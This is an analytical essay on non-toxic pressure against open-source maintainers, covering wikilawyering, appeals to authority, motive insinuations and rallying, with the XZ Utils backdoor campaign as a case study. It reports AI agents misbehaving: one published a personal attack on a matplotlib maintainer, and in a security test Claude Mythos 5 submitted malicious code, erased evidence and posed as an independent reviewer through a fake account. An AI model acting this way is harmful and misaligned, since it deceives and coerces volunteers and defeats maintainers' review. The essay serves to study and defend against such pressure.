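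The message about welcoming newcomers cites a real rule but fails the second question, because the rule is about how to treat people, and a maintainer can welcome a newcomer while turning down their code. If the conduct team explains this and the contributor replies that the team is obviously protecting its friends, the appeal also fails the third question.

Wikipedia's editors call this *wikilawyering*, which Wikipedia's essay on the subject describes as using a rule for some purpose other than getting people to comply with it. According to the essay, Wikipedia has about 73 official policies and 280 guidelines, many of them obscure or overlapping, so an editor who wants to win an argument can probably find one that helps. Research quoted in *Wikipedia and Rules Proliferation* also links wikilawyering to the growth of the rules, because complicated rules leave more ambiguities to debate.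 The policy called "Ignore all rules" has shrunk from 23 words to 16, but it has gained a supplementary page of 579 words. Most software projects have far fewer rules than Wikipedia, but an AI agent could search all of a project's rules in seconds for a sentence that suits its goal.

Wikipedia's guideline on gaming the system has examples that fail each of the three questions. One is an editor who presents a single person's essay as agreed policy. Another is a vandal who accuses someone of breaking the limit on undoing other people's edits, when the limit doesn't apply to undoing vandalism. A third is an editor who keeps pushing a view that the community has clearly rejected.

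People can also obey a rule and still abuse it. Wikipedia's limit on undoing edits exists to prevent feuds, so the site can punish an editor who stays just within it day after day. A contributor would be doing something similar by citing LLVM's weekly interval for reminders to justify a fifteenth reminder after a clear refusal. That interval is for people waiting for a review, which this contributor has already received.

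The same Wikipedia pages warn against accusing people of wikilawyering too quickly. According to the essay, "civil, succinct, and relevant" analysis of policy isn't wikilawyering and is the best way to resolve disputes. The essay also reports a complaint that influential editors use the word to avoid considering other people's claims carefully, and it asks accusers to explain the charge. The guideline excludes honest mistakes, which matters because newcomers often misread rules in their own favour. So a maintainer who thinks a rule doesn't apply should explain why at least once.

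The wikilawyering page is only an essay, which means that Wikipedia's community hasn't formally approved it. Wikipedia's *Don't cite essays or proposals as if they were policy* tells editors not to treat any essay as policy. The comparison with software is also imperfect. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to settle disputes by consensus, so arguing about policy is a large part of how they make decisions, whereas a maintainer usually has the authority to refuse a change even if no written rule covers it.

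### Unwritten values

Two maintainers discuss the slash format in a private chat, then close the pull request with "We talked about it and decided no." The contributor replies that the project has always explained its decisions in public, links to five earlier threads and asks for the reasons. This appeal to openness is sound because the earlier threads show that the custom exists and covers refusals like this one, and because the contributor will be satisfied if the maintainers follow it.

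An unsound appeal to community norms would be, "Open source means anyone can contribute, so you can't just turn people away." Anyone can propose a change, and the licence lets the contributor keep a personal copy of the program that reads slashes, but neither of these freedoms obliges the maintainer to look after the code. Ginn and Arasaratnam similarly say that projects welcome contributions from anyone, anywhere, but that a maintainer's access requires "a higher level of earned trust".

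Contributors also often appeal to merit, as when the agent that matplotlib turned down demanded that the project judge code and not coders. Appeals to openness or merit are hard to answer partly because nobody has the job of deciding what these values require. A contributor can see when they have lost an argument about a written rule, but they can argue about the spirit of open source indefinitely. The best substitute for a ruling is usually the project's past practice. A contributor who dismisses that too is proposing a new norm, which they are free to do, but the maintainer has not violated a norm that the project hasn't adopted.

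### What the community wants

Suppose the contributor links to an open feature request where 60 users have voted for slash dates. The votes are evidence of demand, which the maintainer may have underestimated. But they don't resolve whether 03/04 means March 4 or April 3, and the maintainer doesn't have to follow them unless the project decides such things by vote. The appeal is sound if the contributor presents the votes as evidence and accepts that the maintainer will weigh them against the work of maintaining the feature.

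A claim that "the whole community wants this", with no link, fails the first question. One of the accounts that pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils made a similar claim. "The community" could mean the program's users, the people who write its code or those with a formal say in its decisions, and a speaker can switch between these groups unnoticed. It also includes people who haven't said anything. A user whose files would be misread if the program started guessing at slash dates has no reason to comment on a feature that doesn't exist yet.

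### Employers, experts and the law

The Google developers interviewed by Egelman and colleagues got help with stuck reviews by bringing in a manager, holding a meeting away from the review tool, or writing to an internal email address set up to assist with code reviews. Since Google provides this address, it evidently regards outside help as normal. Google also requires all code to follow its style guides, so a reviewer who cites one to request a change is making a sound appeal to a written rule.

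Appealing to a manager's authority works between two developers at the same company because both have to accept their employer's decisions. "My manager needs this by Friday" sounds similar when a contributor says it to a volunteer maintainer, but the manager has no authority over the volunteer. The deadline may be real, and it may be a good reason for the company to pay someone to maintain the feature, but the volunteer violates no obligation by refusing.

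Appeals to the law can be harder to assess. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any security hole that attackers are exploiting in their products, with an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A manufacturer may trace the hole to an open-source component and ask its maintainers for help, but remains responsible for the report. An email that describes the hole, explains the deadline and asks for help is a sound appeal because it doesn't present the manufacturer's deadline as the maintainer's.

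A less sound appeal reached curl more than a year before those duties began. In *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Request* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the project's leader, published an email that began "I hope this message finds you well". The sender was assessing its "third-party software vendors" to comply with the Act, and asked Stenberg to fill in a table of questions about libcurl, the part of curl that other programs use. The email described the sender's own duty under the Act, not one of Stenberg's. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, advises that most volunteer-run projects aren't manufacturers under the Act, and Gooding (2025) says in *Open Source Maintainers Feeling the Weight of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act* that maintainers may not be obliged to handle such requests.

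The email probably came from someone working through a list of suppliers. Stenberg hadn't refused anything yet, so it wasn't an attempt to overturn a decision. The request would become pressure if he declined and the company cited the Act again as though he were breaking it. Answering just to be helpful can have consequences too. OpenSSF's *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* argues that even "voluntary" security forms act as assurances that companies rely on in contracts and audits, while maintainers typically have no control over how those companies use the software. Stenberg expected more of these emails and ended his commentary with a line of mock code that set a counter of such requests to 1.

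### The OpenJS emails

Security is probably the most powerful authority to cite, because a maintainer who ignores a real vulnerability can harm a lot of people. People who emailed the OpenJS Foundation appealed to security when they demanded fixes for critical vulnerabilities without naming any. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the emails arrived over about six months. The messages were similar but bore different names, and their GitHub-linked email addresses overlapped. The senders also wanted to become maintainers of one of the foundation's popular JavaScript projects.

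The foundation gave none of the senders privileged access. It also noticed a similar pattern at two other popular JavaScript projects that it didn't host, and reported its concerns to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. On 15 April 2024, about two weeks after the discovery of a backdoor in XZ Utils, it published a joint warning with the Open Source Security Foundation. It didn't publicly name the project the senders had targeted, as Meyer (2024) notes in *After a failed Linux backdoor attempt grabs headlines*.

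In the warning, Ginn and Arasaratnam say that such attackers exploit maintainers' sense of duty to their project and community. They tell maintainers to watch for endorsements from unknown accounts, and for false urgency that might make them rush a review or skip a safeguard. They also recommend a written procedure for reporting security problems, which lets a maintainer answer a vague alarm by asking for a proper report.

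The emails pass the first of the three questions, since maintainers have a duty to take major security holes seriously. They fail the second because nobody could tell whether there was a hole, and a real one would have called for a fix, not a new maintainer. The third question is harder to answer because Ginn and Arasaratnam don't say whether the foundation had already replied when the later emails came.

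The day after the warning, Jacob Bachmeyer wrote on the oss-security mailing list that vulnerability claims without useful specifics were a general red flag and that anyone making them was "probably up to no good". That is a little too strong. A frightened user may have misunderstood a news story, and people who find real vulnerabilities often keep the details out of public threads, though they can send them privately to someone who can fix the problem. Bachmeyer also pointed out that the XZ attacker had contributed patches for some time before seeking control, while these senders asked for it almost immediately. He guessed that ordinary criminals had copied the XZ attack, but that is unlikely because, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the emails came before anyone had disclosed it. Arasaratnam said at the time that investigators didn't yet understand the senders' motives.

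Attackers rarely seem to gain control this way. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists 18 entries and attributes two, and possibly a third, to someone handing control to the attacker. Only one of these, XZ Utils, involved a known pressure campaign. Phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their login details, caused five. The survey covers only successful attacks that became public, though, so it can't show how often attackers try this.

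It also leaves out a case in which a false appeal to authority worked. In July 2025, an attacker who had taken over the account of a former maintainer of "is", a JavaScript package, wrote to its main maintainer, Jordan Harband. OpenSourceMalware's *The social engineering playbook attackers use to target OSS maintainers* says the attacker claimed that npm, the registry that distributes the package, had removed the account by mistake. Harband was irritated that npm would remove an owner without telling the others, and restored the account. Harband knew about this kind of attack, having told Cybersecurity Dive after the OpenJS warning that "we're all very lucky" someone had caught it early. But this message made restoring access look like correcting npm's mistake, and Harband would have had to ask npm to learn that it hadn't made one.

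## Insinuations about a maintainer's motives

A maintainer can look up a rule that a contributor cites, but it is harder to answer a contributor who speculates about why the maintainer really said no. In the slash-date dispute, the contributor might write, "I know you wrote the current date reader yourself, so I can see why you'd be protective of it." This is polite, even sympathetic, but it implies that the maintainer's stated reason, years of upkeep, isn't the real one.

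A *motive insinuation* is a suggestion that a maintainer's stated reason for a decision hides a discreditable one, such as pride, laziness, dislike of newcomers or fear of competition. The contributor doesn't have to name the motive, and asking "Is there some other reason you don't want this?" is often enough.

### Why it is hard to answer

Other people can't observe a person's motives, and people are sometimes wrong about their own. The maintainer could link to old bug reports to show how much work each date format causes, but that would only show that the stated reason is good, and someone with a good reason for a decision can still have made it out of pride.

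Denying an accusation of being protective doesn't help a maintainer much, because a protective maintainer would deny it too. Readers learn almost nothing from the denial except that there is something to deny. Silence can look like an admission, as it can after an accusation of breaking a rule, and merging the change is the quickest way to end the pressure.

The insinuation also changes the subject of the thread from whether 03/04 is in March or April to the maintainer's character. Any passer-by can now join in, because having an opinion on someone's character takes no knowledge of the program. The contributor also no longer has to deal with the objection about upkeep.

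The maintainer's best defence is usually a reason that predates the dispute. If a rule against ambiguous date formats has been in the project's documentation for a year, the maintainer can't have made it up to keep this contributor out. This doesn't prove good faith, since people can apply old rules selectively, but others can check that the rule came first.

### Insults, evidence of bias and conflicts of interest

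"You're protecting your own code" contains no rude words, but it alleges a motive for the maintainer's decision, and ignoring it leaves open whether that motive is real. "Only an idiot would close this" is an insult that doesn't explain the decision, so the maintainer can ignore it without leaving such a question open. Some messages both insult the maintainer and allege a motive, such as "You closed this because you're a coward."

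Criticism of bias that cites evidence differs from insinuation because it relies on decisions that other people can examine. For example, the contributor might find twelve similar pull requests that add date formats, and show that the maintainer merged all six from colleagues and closed all six from strangers. This is a serious accusation, but the maintainer can answer it by explaining how the cases differ. Readers can test the evidence by asking whether it would look any different if the maintainer's stated reason were true. If upkeep were the real concern, the maintainer would probably have refused some of the colleagues' formats too, so the pattern counts against the stated reason. The maintainer also wrote the current date reader, but that isn't evidence against the stated reason because it would be true either way.

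A contributor might also point out that the maintainer works for a company that sells an add-on for reading slash dates. That is a conflict of interest, and it matters whatever the maintainer's motives are. A simple remedy is to let another maintainer decide. But if a second maintainer without that conflict also reviews and refuses the change, a contributor who keeps mentioning the first one's employer is insinuating a bad motive.

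### The matplotlib dispute

The best-documented case of an AI agent doing this began with a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, had noticed that the library would run slightly faster if it combined arrays of numbers in a different way. He wrote up the problem, described the solution and measured the gain, which took longer than making the change himself would have. The write-up had the label "Good first issue" because the project wanted a beginner to learn by making the change.

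In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun made the change and opened pull request 31132. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents with little supervision. Its operator later said they had not directed or reviewed what it went on to publish. In its log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent reported finding three places where the new method was safe and cutting the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

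Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that the issue was "intended for human contributors". *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) recounts that matplotlib already required any new code to involve a person who understood the change, and that closing the request was routine. The agent objected in its log that nobody had reviewed the code on technical grounds.

The agent then searched GitHub for Shambaugh's own contributions. It found at least seven performance improvements that matplotlib had merged, and it compared one of them, a 25% speedup, with its own 36%. On this basis, it accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy in a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, with Shambaugh's name in the title. It also linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request. The link was broken, so it replaced the comment with a corrected one. By its own account, everything from the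 pull request to this point took about two hours.

Willison (2026), in a blog entry also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the agent's short comment in full. The agent said it had written a detailed response about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior", linked to it, and added "Judge the code, not the coder" and "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

The agent went much further in the blog post, claiming that the pull request had threatened Shambaugh and made him wonder what his own work was worth. It called this "insecurity, plain and simple" and said he was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, the agent also looked up personal information about him to argue that he was "better than this", and presented invented details as fact.

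Shambaugh replied in the thread that matplotlib keeps some issues for newcomers and that he had followed the project's policy. He told the agent that a contributor who disagrees with a decision should first ask for an explanation. He wrote that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he preferred to wait and see how such a new situation developed.

The agent soon apologised but left the original post online. It said that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair", according to the copy of the apology preserved as Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). The web addresses of the apology and the original post both carry the date 11 February, a day before Shambaugh published his account.

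In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. He thought people who had read his account or the whole thread were less likely to side with it. He was the target and didn't count systematically, but it is plausible that a confident story persuades people who don't see the other side. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotes from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

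After further discussion, matplotlib's maintainers decided that the speedup was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth merging from anyone. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought this contradicted the claim that the issue was a good exercise for beginners, and argued that a technical refusal would have avoided the drama. The maintainers may have learned something new after Shambaugh wrote the issue. But a late reason can look like a replacement for one that failed, even when both are true, so maintainers under suspicion take a risk when they keep explaining themselves.

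The agent was right that Shambaugh had closed the pull request because it came from an AI agent, and he had said so. Criticising that policy was fair, and "Judge the code, not the coder" sums up the criticism. The insinuation was that a secret fear lay behind the policy. The seven merged improvements show that Shambaugh cares about speed, but they don't show whether he closed the pull request out of fear or to save the exercise for a beginner.

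### What a message filter could have seen

The comment in the thread had 21 words, not counting the link and Shambaugh's username, and the linked post was about fifty times as long. A toxicity classifier run on the thread might have flagged "gatekeeping behavior" and "prejudice", though these are accusations rather than terms of abuse. It would have had to follow the link to score "insecurity" or "fiefdom", which appeared only in the post. The link's address included "the-scott-shambaugh-story", which showed who the post was about but not what it said about him.

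The maintainers' own powers had the same limit. They could have hidden the comment, locked the thread or blocked the account, but the post naming Shambaugh would still have been online. He worried that an employer might ask a chatbot about him and get the agent's version. He told Weiss in an interview (*The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, 2026) that the post hadn't bothered him personally, and that he was more concerned that others would read it and form the wrong opinion.

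Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He already knew that the author was an AI agent, so he wasn't afraid that an angry stranger might come after him. He had removed his personal information from data brokers' files, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. A maintainer without these advantages might have found it easier to merge the change.

The matplotlib dispute is a boundary case of non-toxic pressure, because a fairly civil comment pointed to a much less civil post. Shambaugh was entitled to make the decision. The agent seems to have wanted it reversed, since it wrote in its log about appealing to the other maintainers, although Shambaugh has also called the post retaliatory. A permanent public accusation makes refusing harder, and the agent noted in its log that "Public records matter". But non-toxic pressure also requires that no message contain an insult. The comment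 probably meets this condition, though some readers would call "prejudice" insulting. The post probably doesn't, because publicly calling a named volunteer insecure and accusing him of guarding a fiefdom is at least close to an insult.

### Later cases

A month later, a dispute between Wikipedia editors and an agent went differently. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account of that name that wrote articles on AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March 2026, it confirmed that it was an agent, and an editor blocked it. When editors later questioned it on its talk page, one of them posted a string designed to stop systems based on Anthropic's Claude models from responding. The agent answered with a conduct complaint that cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and it asked an uninvolved editor to consider filing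 a formal complaint for it. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

On 12 March, TomWikiAssist (2026) published its side of the story in *The Interrogation*. It had been running an unapproved bot, and it called the block "Fair". It objected to editors' questions about who was behind it and to a string of characters an editor had posted, which it called an attempt to manipulate its responses. This objection attributes a purpose to the editor, but the editor's act was visible on the page and the purpose of such a string is well known. The agent conceded that a human to hold responsible was "a reasonable thing to want". The Wikipedian points out that the agent left out its own conduct complaint.

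Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) presented the affair as an agent complaining of discrimination against bots, but *The Interrogation* doesn't mention discrimination or suggest a hidden motive for the block. The agent's complaint was closer to an appeal to norms than to an insinuation about motives. Gizmodo also reports that the operator "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience.

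A more serious case came in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." According to the institute's incident report, it found the pull request after its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and it stopped all related tests. The model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models.

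Calling a warning unfair puts the maintainer on the defensive, but it isn't a claim about why the maintainer gave it. So neither case clearly repeats what happened at matplotlib. There may be other cases that nobody has written up. In November, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation.

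### Should people discuss motives at all?

A project could forbid contributors to speculate about why a maintainer refused something. A maintainer's vanity has no bearing on whether the slash format would need years of upkeep, so arguing about it can't help anyone decide whether to merge the format. People are also bad at guessing motives, especially just after someone has turned them down. A ban would be easy to understand, and it would spare volunteers an accusation they have no good way to answer. The agent came round to a similar position in its apology, promising to focus on "the work, not the people".

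A maintainer's stated reason for rejecting a contribution can be a pretext. A maintainer who dislikes certain people can find a real fault in almost anything they submit, and overlook the same fault in a friend's code. Each rejection then has a sound reason, but the maintainer applies it selectively. The demographic differences in pushback that Murphy-Hill and Cheng found make this a realistic worry. A ban on discussing motives would stop people from raising it, and the maintainers under suspicion might be the ones enforcing the ban.

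Shambaugh doesn't seem to want such a ban. He told Weiss that he didn't consider the post libellous, and that standing up against perceived injustice is good when people do it. He objected to applying the same standards to "a machine playing a role". That distinction could be hard to use, because someone with a genuine complaint might ask an agent to write it for them.

It seems better to let contributors challenge decisions but ask them not to guess at maintainers' motives. A contributor can ask, "You merged these three formats and closed mine. What's the difference?" without knowing the maintainer's motives, and the maintainer can answer. If the answer is poor, the contributor can ask for a second reviewer or go to the project's conduct team. This would catch a lot of bias, because treating similar proposals differently without a good reason is unfair whatever the motive.

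It works less well for a newcomer who has had one pull request refused and has no pattern to point to. Requiring evidence before anyone may complain would silence many of the people most likely to meet bias. They should be able to ask the project privately whether their case was typical, since the project can check more easily against all its past reviews. An agent has less excuse for complaining without evidence, because it can search a project's history in minutes. MJ Rathbun searched that history for Shambaugh's speedups. If it had instead found another AI agent whose work on a beginners' issue he had accepted, it would have had some evidence that the stated reason wasn't the real one.

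## Rallying outside support, real and invented

*Rallying* is bringing outsiders, real or invented, into a dispute to strengthen one side. In the slash-date dispute, the contributor might ask colleagues to comment on the closed pull request, post a link to it on a popular forum, or open a second account and use it to agree with themselves. A maintainer can put one contributor's accusation of pride down to disappointment, but may start to wonder whether the critics are right if four more people agree.

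### What a crowd does to one person

A crowd of supporters suggests consensus, partly because satisfied users rarely read closed pull requests. If only half of the program's users wanted slash dates, the chance that eight users chosen at random would all be in favour is one in 256, so eight favourable comments from such a group would be good evidence that most users want the change. But if the contributor chose the eight, they would all be in favour however unpopular the change was, and their comments would be almost no evidence of what other users want.

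A crowd also gives the maintainer more comments to answer. At five minutes each, eight replies take 40 minutes, even if nobody in the crowd has commented more than once.

A lone maintainer has no colleague to step in and say that closing the pull request was right, and everyone else in the thread seems to be on the other side. The refusal begins to look like one person's quirk, even if the reason for it is as good as before.

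### Kinds of rallying

The mildest kind is an open call for support. The contributor posts on the project's own forum, "If you need slash dates, please say so on the feature request." People who dislike the idea can see the post too, and the maintainer knows why the comments are arriving.

In selective recruitment, the contributor privately messages six colleagues in the same office who already want the feature. The colleagues are real and may be sincere, but the maintainer thinks they are six unconnected users.

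When somebody links to a dispute from another site, hundreds of people may arrive, most of them having read only one side of the story. The maintainer has the same comments to deal with whether the person who posted the link wanted support or just found the argument interesting.

A *sockpuppet* is an account that poses as an independent person but is run by someone already in the dispute. AI agents can run them too. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, a bystander warned publicly that the agent's pull request was malicious. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent denied the accusation and rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence. It then posed as a user of the software from a second account and claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked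 the second, but the maintainer closed the pull request.

The institute was running the agent, so it could establish who was behind both accounts. Maintainers almost never have evidence that good.

### The campaign against XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2021, Lasse Collin was maintaining it without pay and more or less alone. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next, and Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* reproduces the emails that put pressure on Collin.

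Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's public mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a small settings file for text editors. Other harmless patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

In April, Jia Tan sent a patch for a convenience feature. An account named Jigar Kumar, new to the list, praised the work but complained that it would be years before "the community actually gets" it. That was an appeal to the community's wishes. A second email the next day added that there was "no reason to think anything is coming soon", although Collin had already merged four of Jia Tan's patches. (Cox dates Kumar's first complaint to 22 April, but the timestamps on Securelist's copies are 27 and 28 April.)

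On 19 May, an account named Dennis Ens asked whether XZ for Java, a separate version of the software, was still maintained. Ens had asked a question a week earlier and got no answer. *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (Mensching, 2024) calls the message "a reasonable request asked reasonably". Collin replied the same day and apologised for being slow. He wrote that his resources were too limited, that something had to change in the long term, and that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and "might have a bigger role in the future".

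Kumar returned to the patch on 27 May: "Over 1 month and no closer to being merged." This was a relentless follow-up.

On 7 June, Kumar joined the thread that Ens had started and told Ens that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Kumar wrote that the current maintainer, Collin, had "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". This is a blunt motive insinuation. It is also rallying, because Collin now saw two apparent strangers agree that he was the problem.

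Collin answered the next day, "I haven't lost interest but my ability to care has been fairly limited". He attributed this mostly to long-term mental health issues and reminded readers that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". He had no other good way to rebut a claim about his motives, so he discussed his health on a publicly archived mailing list.

In an email on 14 June, Kumar accused Collin of ignoring patches and told him, "Right now you choke your repo." Kumar then asked, "Why wait until 5.4.0 to change maintainer?", as if only the date were undecided, though Collin hadn't agreed to hand over the project. The email was another follow-up, combined with an appeal to Collin's duty to the project.

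A week later, Ens wrote, "I am sorry about your mental health issues", advised Collin to be aware of his own limits, and added that "the community desires more". Ens suggested that Collin hand over either the Java version or the main one, written in C. No evidence supports the claim about the community, and Ens's sympathetic wording makes Collin's explanation a reason for him to give up part of his project. Mensching points out that Ens didn't offer to do any of the work.

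In a final email on 22 June, Kumar asked again about progress on the patch, then asked Jia Tan directly, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" The question publicly invited Jia Tan to commit the patch, although Collin controlled who could do so.

Collin wrote on 29 June that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was in progress. He also explained that finding a new maintainer was not trivial, because the person would need the skills, the time and a long-term interest in this particular software. Jia Tan seemed to have all three. Kumar and Ens had complained, and Jia Tan was the only person in these exchanges offering help.

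None of the eight emails contains a slur or a threat, though "choke your repo" and "doesn't care" come close to insults. Cox writes that the campaign "worked", which may be a little too simple. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan in reply to a civil question, when only two of Kumar's emails had arrived. He also said he had been thinking about a co-maintainer for a long time, and Jia Tan's patches were a good reason for a promotion. The pressure probably hastened a handover that Collin was already considering.

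Jia Tan could merge changes directly by the end of 2022 and published a release in March 2023. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code among the project's test files and published a version that would install it. The code let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines through the program that handles remote logins. Collin, writing under his account name Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both compromised releases.

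The attackers then needed Linux distributions to adopt the new version, and another group of supporters appeared. On 25 March, an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian, one of the largest distributions, to update its copy. Two other accounts, krygorin4545 and misoeater91, wrote the next day that they had noticed a bug the update would fix. The bug was real, because the backdoor had caused it. When a Debian contributor objected to how Jansen was making the update, krygorin4545 asked whether the bug could "just be fixed" without a policy debate. Debian adopted the new version on 27 March.

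Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power, traced the cause and published a warning on 29 March. The compromised version had reached only the distributions' test releases.

### Who ran the accounts?

People have inferred from how the accounts behaved that one person or group controlled Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens, but nobody has proved it. Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fakes, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* says this belief is widespread. But *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined the project's records and found no direct links between the accounts. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) reports that the person behind the backdoor remains unidentified.

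Securelist considers three explanations. A small team may have run the whole operation, or one person may have controlled all the accounts. Or Jia Tan may have been a genuine contributor who was manipulated in early 2024, and the complaints from Kumar and Ens two years earlier a coincidence. In The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack*, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that the accounts fit the pattern of sockpuppet networks on social media, but that coincidence was possible.

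Coincidence seems unlikely, because within two months Kumar complained about the handling of Jia Tan's patch, called for a new maintainer and then urged Jia Tan to act as one. Still, investigators looked at Kumar and Ens already knowing about the backdoor, which makes any earlier complaint look sinister, while Collin had only the emails to go on.

### Testing whether support is independent

A maintainer who suspects sockpuppets can check for several signs, and it helps to ask how often genuine supporters would show each one.

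Account age is the easiest sign to check. According to *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (Boehs, 2024), Jansen made the Debian request in the same week that the account appeared on Debian's code-hosting site, and krygorin4545 created an encryption key two days before joining the discussion. The Intercept found that the accounts using Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, had keys created on the day of their first posts or a few days before. It also noted that users can generate new keys, so the addresses may have been older. Jia Tan's GitHub account was more than a year old when the pressure began, so it would have passed this check.

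A person's first appearance in a project can be more revealing. People usually arrive with a problem of their own, but Kumar arrived to complain about how somebody else's patch was being treated. Ens arrived asking about features Ens wanted, which looks much more natural.

The maintainer can also search for the account elsewhere. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen databases that criminals had published. An address used for years has often leaked. But some people keep a separate address for mailing lists, and a patient attacker can build a history. Securelist counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects.

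Similarities in writing and email addresses are weaker evidence. Securelist noticed similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the emails from Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens, and all three addresses combined a name with a number at a free provider. But many genuine contributors also write English as a second language and have a number in their address.

Requests that arrive close together can also look coordinated when they aren't, because a real bug affects many people in the same week. Around the time of the Debian request, an employee of the password-manager company 1Password asked another project to move to the compromised version of XZ. Boehs investigated and concluded that it was unfortunate timing.

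Finally, the maintainer can see what an account does after the dispute. Boehs found no further trace of Kumar. Ens returned to the list in March 2024 with a timing test in which the Java version took more than 17 minutes to compress a large file and the C version took about seven. An ordinary user might well have written that, but an accomplice might have too, since Ens also asked when the next changes would arrive.

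Genuine users often disappear too. Przymus and Durieux studied 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 GitHub events, and divided the attack into phases. In the phase that included the pressure on Collin, eight people joined the 29 previously active on the list, and six of the eight were active only during that phase. Przymus and Durieux identify two new users who pressured Collin, so at least four of the six did not. A maintainer who treated every short-lived account as a sockpuppet would have accused them too.

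Several of these signs tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A privacy-minded newcomer will probably have a new address, no history in the project and no presence elsewhere, so those three signs shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

Often the maintainer doesn't need to know whether a supporter is independent. The Debian team could check whether the bug existed without knowing who krygorin4545 was. Independence matters most when a message adds only another person's agreement. In the Mythos test, for example, the second account offered a favourable opinion of the code but no test result. The maintainer can ask such a supporter for something checkable, such as a file that the program fails to read. That file would be useful even if a sockpuppet supplied it.

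### Detecting suspicious accounts automatically

Software can search many projects for unusual accounts, but someone has to specify what to look for. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) collected public records from XZ Utils and 19 similar projects and stored them in a graph database, which represents people, code changes and projects as points joined by lines. Nealon first searched for people who had merged their own pull requests without a review by anyone else.

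Of the 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had done this. Nealon kept the 19 who had first done it within two years of their earliest contribution, then removed those who had started more than four years ago and some cases with inconsistent dates. That left four people, including Jia Tan. Another had become a project's main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person. The third had contributed for years before the project moved to GitHub, and the fourth appeared to work for the same company as the maintainer.

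The search returned four names, only one of them a known attacker, so its precision was one in four. That may be acceptable if a person only has to check four names, but the test favoured the search. Nealon designed the search around Jia Tan's known behaviour and adjusted the limits after seeing the results. With only one known attacker in the data, nobody can estimate recall for other attacks. The search would also have flagged Jia Tan late, because Jia Tan first merged an unreviewed pull request in December 2022, about six months after the pressure on Collin. It couldn't have found Kumar and Ens at all, because it looks for self-merged pull requests and they worked by email.

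Identity checks address the problem more directly. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, suggest asking for a digital proof of identity when a project promotes a contributor to maintainer. Debian maintainers already meet new colleagues and check their identity documents before accepting their encryption keys. This makes it harder for one person to become a maintainer under two names, although Lins and colleagues warn that attackers can steal or borrow identities. Checking maintainers does little about a crowd of commenters, because few projects would ask everyone who comments for identification.

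### Wikipedia's rule on canvassing

Real supporters raise a different question, which is how a contributor may fairly recruit them. Wikipedia's editors have argued about this for years, because they settle disputes by consensus and a one-sided crowd can distort it. Their guideline on canvassing lets editors tell others about a discussion in order to broaden it, but not in order to swing the result. It judges a notice by four criteria:

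| | Acceptable | Canvassing |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A limited number of notices | Mass posting |
| Message | Neutral | Biased |
| Audience | Chosen without regard to opinion | Chosen for their opinion |
| Transparency | Open | Secret |

A notice has to be acceptable in scale, wording, audience and transparency. A single post on the project's forum saying "There's a discussion about slash dates in this thread" passes. Private messages to six colleagues who want the feature are few and might be neutrally worded, but they fail on audience and transparency. Wikipedia deals with sockpuppets under a separate policy, because a person who invents supporters hasn't notified anyone.

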